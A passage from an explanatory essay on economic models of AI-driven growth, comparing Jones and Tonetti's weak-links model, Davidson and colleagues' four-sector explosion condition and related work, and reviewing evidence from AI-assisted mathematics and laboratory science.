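| Baseline, percent a year (maximum) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
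| Gap, points a year (minimum) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (minimum) | 57% | 87% | 134% | – |

Jones and Tonetti don't calculate the lost growth for the last column. With a gap of only 0.1 points, their formula would guarantee a loss of no more than about 3 percent.

The 87 percent figure also rests on the assumption that machines would have improved just as fast if they had never taken on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that inventors would probably have worked on other things. So the figure measures how much past growth depended on new automation, not what would have happened if automation had been banned in 1950.

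The losses are smaller if automation stops later. Had it stopped in 1987, car making would have lost 57 percent of its TFP growth up to 2017, and retail and software 50 percent each. The computer industry would have lost only 20 percent, because its baseline growth was already 9 percent a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

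### One automation process for goods and ideas

To look forward, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The stock of ideas, $Q$, grows according to

$$\dot Q=\bar q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

with $\lambda=1$ and $\phi=-2$, which is the same as $\beta=3$. Here $R$ is a fixed share of the economy's output of final goods, so a laboratory in effect buys research with the same mixture of food, transport and office work that everyone else consumes. Economists call this a "lab equipment" model. Anything that makes ordinary goods cheaper to produce makes research cheaper by the same proportion.

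Jones and Tonetti describe a flywheel in which new ideas make both machines and people more productive. The stock of ideas initially grows by 1 percent a year, which makes machines 4.1 percent better at their tasks each year and people 0.5 percent better. As the gap widens, firms give machines more tasks. That raises output and therefore research spending, so new ideas arrive faster than they otherwise would.

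Using one automation process for everything keeps the model simple but limits what it can represent. In the model, machines do 81 percent of the tasks in private business in 2023, so they also do 81 percent of the tasks behind research, whether the subject is software or cancer. AI therefore can't transform mathematics in the model while leaving nursing unchanged. Models with separate research sectors allow for this, and they tend to produce faster growth.

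### Two calibrations

Jones and Tonetti run the model under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern and machines improve as they have in private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve like the computer industry's |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between machines and people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
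| Growth in income per person in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old 2 percent trend | 13% higher in 2060 | about 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the first calibration, people's income after forty years of accelerating growth is what it would have been about six years later without the acceleration. The paper's subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, refers to this result.

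Some of the modest rise in growth from 2 to 2.5 percent may have little to do with AI. The model matches past growth only if general efficiency falls by 0.6 percent a year, perhaps because firms have used people and machines less well. In the simulation, this decline slowly fades to zero. Once it has gone, growth is at least 0.6 percentage points higher than if the decline had continued, which is more than the whole rise. How much of the rise comes from faster automation therefore depends on how quickly the decline fades, and there is no evidence on that.

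The second calibration starts with a jump in growth to 4.2 percent in 2020, and nothing like that happened in the United States. The dates are better read as years since machines everywhere began to improve at the pace of computers. On that reading, growth approaches 10 percent about twenty years after the change begins.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the minimum gap at 5 points a year and income in 2060 at 19 percent above trend. In March, they put that income at 13 percent above trend. In slides presented in May, Charles Jones put income at 15 percent above trend in the first scenario and growth at 13 percent by 2040 in the second. These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two scenarios.

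### The last few tasks

Each calibration has three possible endings, depending on what happens to the tasks that machines find hardest.

If machines can never do 3 percent of the tasks, growth accelerates for a while and then falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night and running a kindergarten class. By their formula, unlimited machine work on 95 percent of the economy raises output only 3.6-fold at $\sigma=0.3$, assuming no workers move into the remaining 5 percent.

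If machines eventually do every task, capital receives all the income and growth explodes. In the baseline case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and capital's share of income settles at a constant level.

In the first calibration, where automation is slow, whether it is ever complete makes almost no difference for 75 years, and the three paths are indistinguishable over that time. Whether automation is ever complete matters much sooner in the second calibration, where automation is fast, because income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

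Whether growth explodes in the baseline case depends on the overall strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti write as

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_L+\frac{s_K^*}{1-s_K^*}\,\theta_K\right)$$

Here $\theta_K$ and $\theta_L$ are the percentage improvements in machines and people when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent, and $s_K^*$ is capital's long-run share of income. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1. If it is below 1, growth settles at $\Phi n/(1-\Phi)$, where $n$ is population growth.

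They report a $\Phi$ of 2.06 for the computer calibration and 0.95 for private business. The second figure rests on a long-run capital share of 0.36, and that number doesn't follow from their own formula:

$$s_K^*=\frac{1}{\mu(1-\sigma)}=\frac{1}{3.46\times0.7}\approx0.41$$

The parameter $\mu$ describes how sharply machines' advantage falls in the hardest tasks. A value of 3.97 would give a share of 0.36, so either the printed $\mu$ or the printed share is wrong. With 0.41, $\Phi$ for private business rises to about 1.13, and growth in the "continuation of historical patterns" becomes explosive.

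The private-business case is close to the threshold. With the other parameters unchanged, $\Phi$ reaches 1 when capital's share is 37.7 percent, and the simulated share in the March draft is 37.1 percent. The long-run growth rate is just as sensitive to the parameters. Jones and Tonetti calculate 19 percent a year from $\Phi=0.95$ and population growth of 1 percent. The rate would be 9 percent with $\Phi=0.9$ and 49 percent with $\Phi=0.98$. If the population stopped growing, the rate would be zero for any $\Phi$ below 1.

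The mistake changes the forecast for this century very little, because even with $\Phi=1.13$, a rough calculation puts infinite output more than a hundred years away. But the March draft can't be cited as evidence that historical patterns of automation lead to a finite growth rate.

### Models with faster growth

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also use complementary tasks, but get much faster growth. They rank tasks by how much computation each one needs, and let machines take on harder tasks as computing improves. If the tail of ever more complex tasks is long enough, people always have work and wages can rise forever. But if the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, machines reach it on a definite date. They put that date 20 years away, or five in the aggressive scenario.

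After that date, output grows in proportion to capital, as in the example with 35 cents of output per dollar. The main model has no research sector, so its growth rate settles at a high level and does not explode. Wages collapse at full automation, and can start falling earlier if machines free up workers faster than the economy builds capital for them to work with. Korinek and Suh also consider resources that nobody can make more of, such as land, which become the bottleneck once labour no longer is. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such resource, so it predicts explosive growth too easily.

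In Epoch AI's GATE model, investors decide how much to spend on computing. This spending and better software raise effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This compute also runs the AI workers that do those tasks. Under GATE's default settings, world output grows at double-digit rates before AI can do every task, even though the task elasticity is below 1 and the model includes costs of investing too quickly.

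Investment explains a large part of the difference. Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20 percent of output, whatever the return. Suppose an AI worker, including its chips and any robot body, costs \$100,000, produces \$100,000 of output a year, and loses a tenth of its value annually. Once such workers do all the work, an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output grows by 10 percent a year, while one that reinvests half grows by 40 percent. With returns that high, people would probably invest more than 20 percent. But 40 percent growth is optimistic, because people would also want to consume some of their new wealth and chip factories take years to build.

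### Which assumptions matter most

The formula for steady automation gives a rough way to compare these forecasts. If capital's share of income stays stable, each extra percentage point on the annual automation rate adds $1/(1-\sigma)$ percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Every column of the table starts from the historical rates of 2 percent growth and 1.7 percent automation a year.

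| Human tasks that machines take over each year | Growth at $\sigma=0.3$ | Growth at $\sigma=0.5$ | Growth at $\sigma=0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business, 1950–2023) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.4% (twice as fast) | 4.4% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 4.2% (the computer industry) | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| 20% | 28% | 39% | 49% |

The speed of automation affects these forecasts more than the elasticity does. Raising the elasticity from Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 to GATE's 0.61 multiplies the extra growth from automation by 1.8, whereas the automation rates that people consider plausible for AI differ by a factor of ten or more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

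High growth rates can't last unless there are enough machines to do the newly automated tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, the capital stock is 2.5 times annual output. If output grew by 14 percent a year and investment stayed at 20 percent of output, that ratio would fall to about 1, so each machine would have to do far more work. If machines can't improve that quickly, capital becomes scarce, its share of income rises and growth falls short of the figures in the table. Whether the economy can sustain the growth that rapid automation makes possible therefore depends on the accumulation of AI workers.

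Whether automation can be completed has little effect on growth while people still do a fair number of tasks, but it becomes decisive once few are left. If the human share of tasks fell by 1.7 percent a year, it would take about 95 years to drop from 19 percent to below 4 percent, compared with eight years if it fell by 20 percent a year.

### How far the past is a guide

Most criticism of Jones and Tonetti concerns the speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Earlier machines each did one thing, so automating a new task meant inventing a new machine. The essay argues that about ten years ago, AI systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

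The essay then extends this to physical work, predicting that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth depends on. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop mattering, because energy and materials would be scarce instead of labour.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. An automation rate estimated from tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets needn't apply to a machine that can learn most office jobs. The rate can also change, as Jones and Tonetti estimate it has for software, where it has risen substantially over time.

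The second half needs much more to go right. At $\sigma=0.3$, growth of 30 percent requires machines to take over about 21 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, 12 times the historical rate. That is possible if one kind of robot can do nearly any job and enough of them can be built. At \$50,000 each, 100 million robots would cost \$5 trillion, about a sixth of a year's US output. The country could afford that, so the harder limit would be the factories, motors and batteries needed to make them. The essay describes hardware engineering as the main constraint on robots today. If energy becomes the bottleneck, growth would again depend on $\sigma$, in this case on how well other inputs can substitute for electricity.

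Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all transformed life, and that many of them also automated parts of research. Yet he sees no sign that any of them raised the US economy's long-run growth rate. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next such invention. In his May slides, Jones points out that driverless cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

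This record is good evidence that a technology can be astonishing without raising growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of those inventions automated most human tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's model implies that growth accelerates when a technology does. The driverless car is the more useful example because it shows how long the last few percent of a task can take to automate, even when the first 90 percent went quickly. The automation rate has to account for this delay.

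Jones leaves open whether future growth will resemble the past. He and Tonetti present their two calibrations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of them. In the article that Conversable Economist discusses, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. According to a note in the article's Chinese translation, 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones finished the article before going on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic.

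Moll and Imas (2026) reach similar numbers in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, a response to forecasts such as Dario Amodei's of 10 to 15 percent a year. They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They also note that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. By the formula in the table, even their baseline requires machines to take over human tasks about twice as fast as they have since 1950, and growth of 10 percent requires them to do so more than four times as fast as they have since then.

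## How faster research in software and chips affects the wider economy

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every part of the economy automates at the same pace. Davidson and colleagues instead let automation differ between four sectors and ask when faster research in one of them leads to explosive growth in the whole economy. In their model, automating a task in chip research matters far more than automating one in software.

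### Four sectors and two loops

The four sectors are software research, hardware research, general research (which improves all other technology) and final output, the goods and services that make up GDP. AI workers can do some of the tasks in each sector. Their total capacity, $M$, depends on three things:

$$M=S\times H\times C$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $H$ is the computing power that a dollar buys, and $C$ is the money invested in chips. If all three double, the economy can run eight times as many AI workers.

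The technological loop could begin when a laboratory finds a way to run its models with half the computing power. The same chips can then run twice as many AI workers, some of whom help design better chips. Those chips run still more AI workers, who can go back to improving software.

In the economic loop, AI workers that answer phones or manage warehouses raise output and people's incomes, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that economies already have a weaker version of this loop, because extra output pays for extra machines. That loop runs into diminishing returns when there aren't enough people to work with the machines. AI weakens this limit by letting capital do the work of people.

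### The condition for explosive growth

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 percent. If the two loops then add more than another 1 percent, each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes. For these four sectors, a simplified version of the condition is

$$a_S r_S+a_H r_H+a_Y+\frac{a_G r_G}{s_L}>1$$

The $a$ terms are automated shares for software research, hardware research, final output and general research. They count only tasks that AI takes over from people, so today's computers and tractors don't count. The $r$ terms are returns to research, and $s_L$ is labour's share of income. Each term is the percentage that one sector adds to the AI workforce:

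- **Software research, $a_S r_S$.** A 1 percent larger AI workforce raises research input by $a_S$ percent, which eventually makes software $a_S r_S$ percent more efficient.
- **Hardware research, $a_H r_H$.** The same steps raise the computing power that a dollar buys.
- **Final output, $a_Y$.** The extra AI workers raise output, and firms invest part of the gain in buildings and equipment, which raises output again. In the end output rises by $a_Y$ percent, and so does spending on chips.
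- **General research, $a_G r_G/s_L$.** Better technology also raises output, and dividing by $s_L$ adds the investment that follows.

Davidson and colleagues use returns of about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for general research. With a labour share of 60 percent, the terms come to this:

| Sector | Contribution if AI does every task | Contribution if AI does 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
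| Software research | 1 | 0.13 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 0.65 |
| Final output | 1 | 0.13 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Total | 7.53 | 0.98 |

The total reaches 1 at just over 13 percent automation, which matches the threshold Davidson and colleagues report for automating every sector equally. Hardware research alone could bring the total to 1 at 20 percent automation, while software research alone would need about 100 percent.

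The simplified version makes a hardware research task five times as important as a task in final output, whereas Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten. But it still shows why their threshold is so low. Two thirds of the total comes from hardware, and automating 13 percent of final output by itself would leave the economy far from explosive growth.

Growth also rises before the threshold, slowly at first and then very quickly. In the simplified version, long-run output growth is 1.4 times its original rate when AI does 4 percent of tasks in every sector, 2.3 times at 8 percent and 9 times at 12 percent. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that growth doubles at 8 percent. Nobody can measure an economy's automated share to within a few percentage points, so forecasts near the threshold are very unreliable.

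### How reliable are the returns?

The return of 5 for hardware comes from Bloom and colleagues. It is the inverse of their $\beta$ of 0.2 for computer chips, which is roughly the annual growth in chip research (6.8 percent) divided by the annual growth in transistor numbers (35 percent).

For the US economy as a whole, a $\beta$ of about 3 implies returns of around 0.3. The returns for corn are lower still, between 0.14 and 0.22, depending on which kinds of crop research are included.

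The hardware figure depends on which companies' spending counts as chip research:

| Research included | Growth of research per year | Returns | Threshold for hardware alone | Threshold for all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6.8% | 5.1 | 19% | 13% |
| Only the part related to semiconductors, judged by patents | 4.8% | 7.3 | 14% | 10% |
| Broader measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 7.6% | 4.6 | 22% | 14% |

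These differences hardly matter. A bigger concern is that Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, whereas the number of AI workers depends on useful computing power per dollar. If useful computing power per dollar doubled every three years instead of every two, returns would fall to 3.4, and the thresholds would rise to 29 percent for hardware alone and 17 percent for all sectors.

The returns to general research are the least certain, but they have little effect on the threshold. Bloom and colleagues also studied US-listed companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a sign of new ideas. Those results imply returns of roughly 0.6 to 1.1. Using a return of 1 instead of 0.32 would lower the threshold for all sectors only from about 13 to 11.5 percent.

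All of these estimates come from periods when research grew by a few percent a year. Research would grow many times faster in an explosion, and returns could be quite different. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two relevant topics for future work: measuring returns when growth isn't steady, and estimating the condition for a model with economic feedback.

### Automating software research alone

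In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, AI automates all software research and nothing else. Software progress accelerates, but GDP growth doesn't change.

With returns of exactly 1, software would improve at a steady rate if the laboratory had a fixed stock of chips. Progress speeds up because people keep designing and buying more chips, which makes the number of AI researchers grow faster.

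GDP doesn't respond because nobody outside the software laboratories uses AI workers. Under the simplified condition, if AI did a little over a sixth of the tasks in both software and hardware research and none elsewhere, AI technology would improve explosively while GDP growth stayed the same. Real firms would surely find uses for such capable AI, but rapid progress in AI raises GDP only as fast as other industries can use it.

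When AI also does 5 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors, the total in the simplified condition rises from 1 to 1.33. Hardware research contributes 0.25 of that 0.33 increase. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, the economy then reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, in about six years.

That date relies on unrealistic investment rates, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, which include a spending boom. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace it would grow about 1,200-fold in six years. Even if the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, spending on chips would have to rise about 150-fold. If that spending started at 1 percent of GDP, it would reach one and a half times today's GDP.

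The outcome also depends on software returns. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, the total stays above 1 only if software returns are at least 0.67. Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for efficiency returns extends down to 0.45. Davidson and colleagues note that when the total is only slightly above 1, the singularity could be many decades away.

### When tasks are complements

The most important assumption behind these results is that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 1. AI workers can then keep raising output by doing more of the same few tasks. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks that people do now, a million times as many AI workers would double the economy's effective supply of labour. At $\sigma=0.5$, an unlimited number of AI workers would raise that supply only 11 percent above what people could provide alone.

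Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter. When AI workers become abundant but can do only some of the tasks, the feedback loops weaken, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". They still find that explosive growth is possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The CES formula shows how fast that is. A 1 percent increase in AI workers raises the effective supply of labour by $s$ percent, where $s$ is the AI workers' share of labour costs. When $\sigma$ is 1, this share always equals the automated share. To keep it constant when tasks are complements, the automated share has to satisfy

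$$\frac{a}{1-a}=\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{M}{L}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where $M/L$ is the capacity of AI workers relative to people. This table gives the automated share needed to keep AI workers at 13 percent of labour costs, which would keep the feedback as strong as it is at the 13 percent threshold:

| AI capacity relative to people | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=0.75$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.3$ |
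|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13% | 19% | 28% | 36% |
| 100 times | 13% | 43% | 79% | 93% |
| 10,000 times | 13% | 71% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| 1 million times | 13% | 88% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

The low threshold therefore applies only at the start. With $\sigma=0.5$, once an economy has 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, AI must do 79 percent of the tasks to keep the feedback loops at the same strength.

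Once people do only a few of the tasks, AI labour keeps its share of costs only if the fraction of tasks done by people falls at least $1-\sigma$ times as fast as AI labour grows relative to human labour. If AI labour grows tenfold a year and $\sigma=0.5$, machines must take over about two thirds of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this fraction fell by 1.7 percent a year in the past. At that rate, and with the same $\sigma$, AI labour could grow only about 3.4 percent a year faster than human labour before its share of costs began to fall.

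Falling short of these rates doesn't necessarily end the acceleration. When AI workers are very cheap, giving them a new task raises output immediately, even if their share of costs is falling. But in an explosion the number of AI workers grows faster and faster, so the pace of automation has to keep rising too.

Near-complete automation is more plausible in some sectors than in others. A software laboratory might hand nearly all of its work to AI within a few years. Chip research also involves developing new materials and getting new manufacturing equipment to work. If AI could do only half of those tasks, the hardware term, which accounts for most of the total, would shrink towards zero as AI workers became abundant.

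### A second set of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones points out that bottlenecks can slow growth twice, which he calls the "double bottleneck" problem. The slowest tasks in a laboratory hold back its research. When the improved products reach the economy, the industries that improve most slowly hold back overall productivity.

Suppose AI makes research ten times faster in industries that produce half of GDP and doesn't change research in the other half. Suppose also, for simplicity, that ideas don't get harder to find. Productivity then grows by 10 percent a year in the fast half and 1 percent in the slow half, so the economy initially grows by 5.5 percent a year.

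If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves' products is 0.5, growth doesn't stay at that rate. The fast half's products become so cheap that people spend a growing share of their income on the slow half's products. Overall growth falls to 3.7 percent after 20 years and 2 percent after 50, even though research still produces 10 percent growth a year in the fast half. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

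Jones sees the same pattern in health. Curing every cancer would still leave people exposed to heart disease, stroke and dementia, so greatly extending healthy life requires progress against many diseases. Likewise, making productivity grow ten times faster across the whole economy would require AI to overcome the bottlenecks in a large share of all research.

Davidson and colleagues' baseline does not model how slow industries hold back the rest of the economy, because a single sector stands for all general research. But that sector's low return of 0.32 may already reflect some of this effect. Slow industries have held back American TFP growth, which may be one reason research on the economy as a whole seems to yield so much less than research on chips. If so, adding a second bottleneck at full strength would count some of this drag twice. But AI could make progress much more uneven than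 it has been, and then the historical return would be too high.

Jones disagrees with Davidson and colleagues mainly about what AI workers do next. Jones argues that the slow industries stay slow, but in Davidson and colleagues' network model, better chips and software make AI workers so plentiful that they can also help in those industries, if they are able to do the work. For example, AI workers could take over a care home's paperwork but couldn't help residents out of bed without capable robots. The faster such robots arrive, the weaker the second bottleneck is.

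### Building and testing

The equations also treat the feedback as nearly instant. In them, a better chip design immediately raises the number of AI workers, and those workers start on the next design right away. In reality, manufacturers have to build the chips before more AI workers can run on them.

Delays matter most in hardware, the sector on which the thresholds depend. Chan and colleagues note that software improvements can go back into research almost immediately, whereas hardware usually depends on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. If a new generation of chips takes three years from design to mass production, a six-year explosion leaves time for only two generations. If each round of feedback quadruples the AI workforce, the workforce grows 16-fold a year when a round takes six months, but only 59 percent a year when a round takes three years.

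Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such delays change the kind of growth that is possible. He uses "generation time" for the time one round of the loop takes. A singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, requires infinitely many rounds, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a singularity.

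In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers take two years to double in speed. AI researchers running on the faster computers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than six months, speed quadruples each year once that limit is reached and remains finite.

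Under Ord's result, an explosion could still be fast and harmful, because each round can bring a bigger improvement than the last, making growth faster than exponential. But the result implies that the date of a singularity in a continuous model is a poor guide to when anything will happen. The model's predictions for the years before that date are more reliable, but only while the generation time is short compared with the model's doubling time.

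Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops in AI development, which improve software, improve chip technology and build more chips. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50, 65 and 80 percent respectively. The loop with the highest estimate needs new factories. These figures are judgements, and they aren't independent support for Davidson and colleagues' conclusions, because they draw on early mathematical work by two of the same economists.

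Faster chip research could shorten some delays in software research. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but part of an experiment is a chain of calculations, each of which depends on the one before. Trammell points out that faster chips can speed up this chain, but extra chips can't. Davidson and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish between more chips and faster ones.

General research has delays of its own. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI systems much smarter than people might not greatly speed up technology, because scientists still have to run experiments, create supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation. Better simulations could replace some of the experiments. Where they can't, a laboratory can run more trials at once but doesn't get the first result any sooner, just as in the earlier drug example.

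### From new ideas to GDP

An invention raises GDP only when firms use it, which can take a long time. Suppose frontier technology has been improving by 1 percent a year, and each year the average firm closes a tenth of the gap between its productivity and the frontier. If AI raises frontier progress to 10 percent a year, the average firm's productivity growth rises to only 4.5 percent after five years and 6.7 percent after ten, though it eventually reaches 10 percent. Slow adoption therefore delays the gains, and in the meantime GDP growth understates how fast the frontier is moving.

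Some evidence suggests that the problem may lie more in the step from research to wider economic growth than in research itself. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes work by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, who followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and that firms with new ideas still grow. But growth has fallen for all firms, with or without new ideas.

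This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Measurement may explain part of the conflict. A patent isn't a fixed amount of progress, so firms could produce more patents per dollar while each one added less to the economy. But Fort and colleagues also found a stable link between ideas and firms' growth, which counts against this explanation.

If Fort and colleagues are right, the returns to general research could be well above 0.32, and AI would find useful ideas more easily than the network model assumes. Something else would be holding growth down. The Economic Innovation Group suggests slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower labour force growth, and regulation and lobbying that protect large companies. Fort and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

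The explanations have different implications for AI. A slow-growing labour force might reduce annual growth by a percentage point, which would matter little if AI added ten points, and AI could do the work of some of the missing workers. The slow spread of new methods between firms is more serious because it delays every gain. AI might speed this up by showing a small firm how to use a method that only its largest competitor has mastered. Rules that stop new firms from entering a market would remain however capable AI became.

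These delays weaken the economic loop much more than the technological one. A few AI companies and chip makers can improve software and hardware without waiting for hospitals or builders to change how they work, and investors can pay for the chips years before the profits arrive. But if those profits take too long, investors may stop paying, and slow adoption in the rest of the economy would then slow AI research as well.

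## What has been observed in research fields and in GDP

Task models predict that AI will first speed up research that consists mostly of thinking, then research that needs laboratories, and that GDP will respond later still. The evidence from research up to December 2026 roughly fits that order. But many models predict the same order, so most of the evidence does little to show which model is right.

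### Mathematics

Proofs need no chemicals or patients, so mathematics shows what happens when AI can do almost all of the work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved within six months. The previous record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 were solved between 1992 and 2025. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

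Thirty-two in six months is a rate of 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and at least 70 times the average since 1992 of less than one a year. The average is the better baseline, but comparing against it still makes AI look slightly better than it should, because these six months attracted attention for being so unusual.

Under the ceiling formula, a 70-fold increase in problems solved is possible only if the tasks that AI can't do made up less than 12 percent of the original effort at $\sigma=0.5$, or less than 35 percent at $\sigma=0.75$. So either AI now does nearly all the work of solving these problems, or the tasks substitute for one another more easily than most modellers assume.

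Ranking problems by mentions provides some evidence that AI isn't solving only the easy ones, since mathematicians don't usually write about an easy problem for decades. AI's results also aren't mainly counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

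The largest single batch of results came from OpenAI on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27 percent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost \$100 to \$1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about 11 times, to between \$1,100 and \$11,000. The higher figure is about a month's pay for a mathematician.

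The 9 percent success rate also raises the possibility that part of the surge is temporary. Mathematicians had accumulated unsolved problems over many decades, and a new AI model can quickly work through the ones it is able to solve. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model predicts a burst of progress that fades until a better AI model arrives. At 64 solutions a year, a list of 100 problems would last about 19 months. The count therefore shows that AI has greatly raised the number of solved problems, but not yet that the higher rate will last.

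### Whether solved problems measure research output

Many mathematicians object to the count itself. Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that answers alone are less useful than outsiders think, because people who lack understanding often can't work out which question they need answered. DeMillo and Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and generalised it. They call OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts industrial pollution, and say people don't have enough attention to do this for so many.

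Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, describes a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the number of results explodes, but mathematical progress stalls. Litt offers this as a scenario to avoid rather than a prediction.

The disagreement is about what $Y$ stands for in the model. If output is solved problems, hardly any bottleneck is left, but if it is mathematics that people understand, reading, explaining and choosing good questions are still human tasks. Suppose the search for proofs used to take 60 percent of mathematicians' effort, and AI reduces that effort to zero. The output of mathematics that people understand then rises at most 6.25-fold at $\sigma=0.5$, and it rises 2.5-fold at $\sigma=0$.

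The gain for an individual can be smaller still. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI makes them about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, even though it can often do hours of their work in a few minutes. A task model with $\sigma=0.5$ predicts a 50 percent gain if AI eliminates the time needed for 18 percent of the old work. With no substitution between tasks, the same gain would require eliminating the time needed for a third of the work. dynomight suspects that the real gains will come from changing how people do mathematics, since AI has so far only sped up parts of an old routine.

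The results matter for forecasts of economic growth only if they can be used. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find uses for some of them. He adds, without much enthusiasm, that they could also leave that job to AI. If AI systems can understand and apply each other's theorems, scarce human attention would still limit what mathematicians know but would no longer limit technology. DeMillo and Lipton's objection is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for economic growth.

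### Laboratory science

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists in many fields use AI. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and analysed an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. They say it saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

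About 41 percent of them also have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent have a backlog that has shrunk. According to Peter Hall's news report on the survey, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 44 percent say their main bottleneck has moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments, over the past two years.

To see why bottlenecks would have this effect, suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. AI then doubles the number of hypotheses and saves the staff enough time on paperwork to run one extra test a month. The number of tests rises by only 10 percent, and the backlog grows by nine hypotheses a month. The laboratory gains a little more than 10 percent, because it can choose the most promising hypotheses to test.

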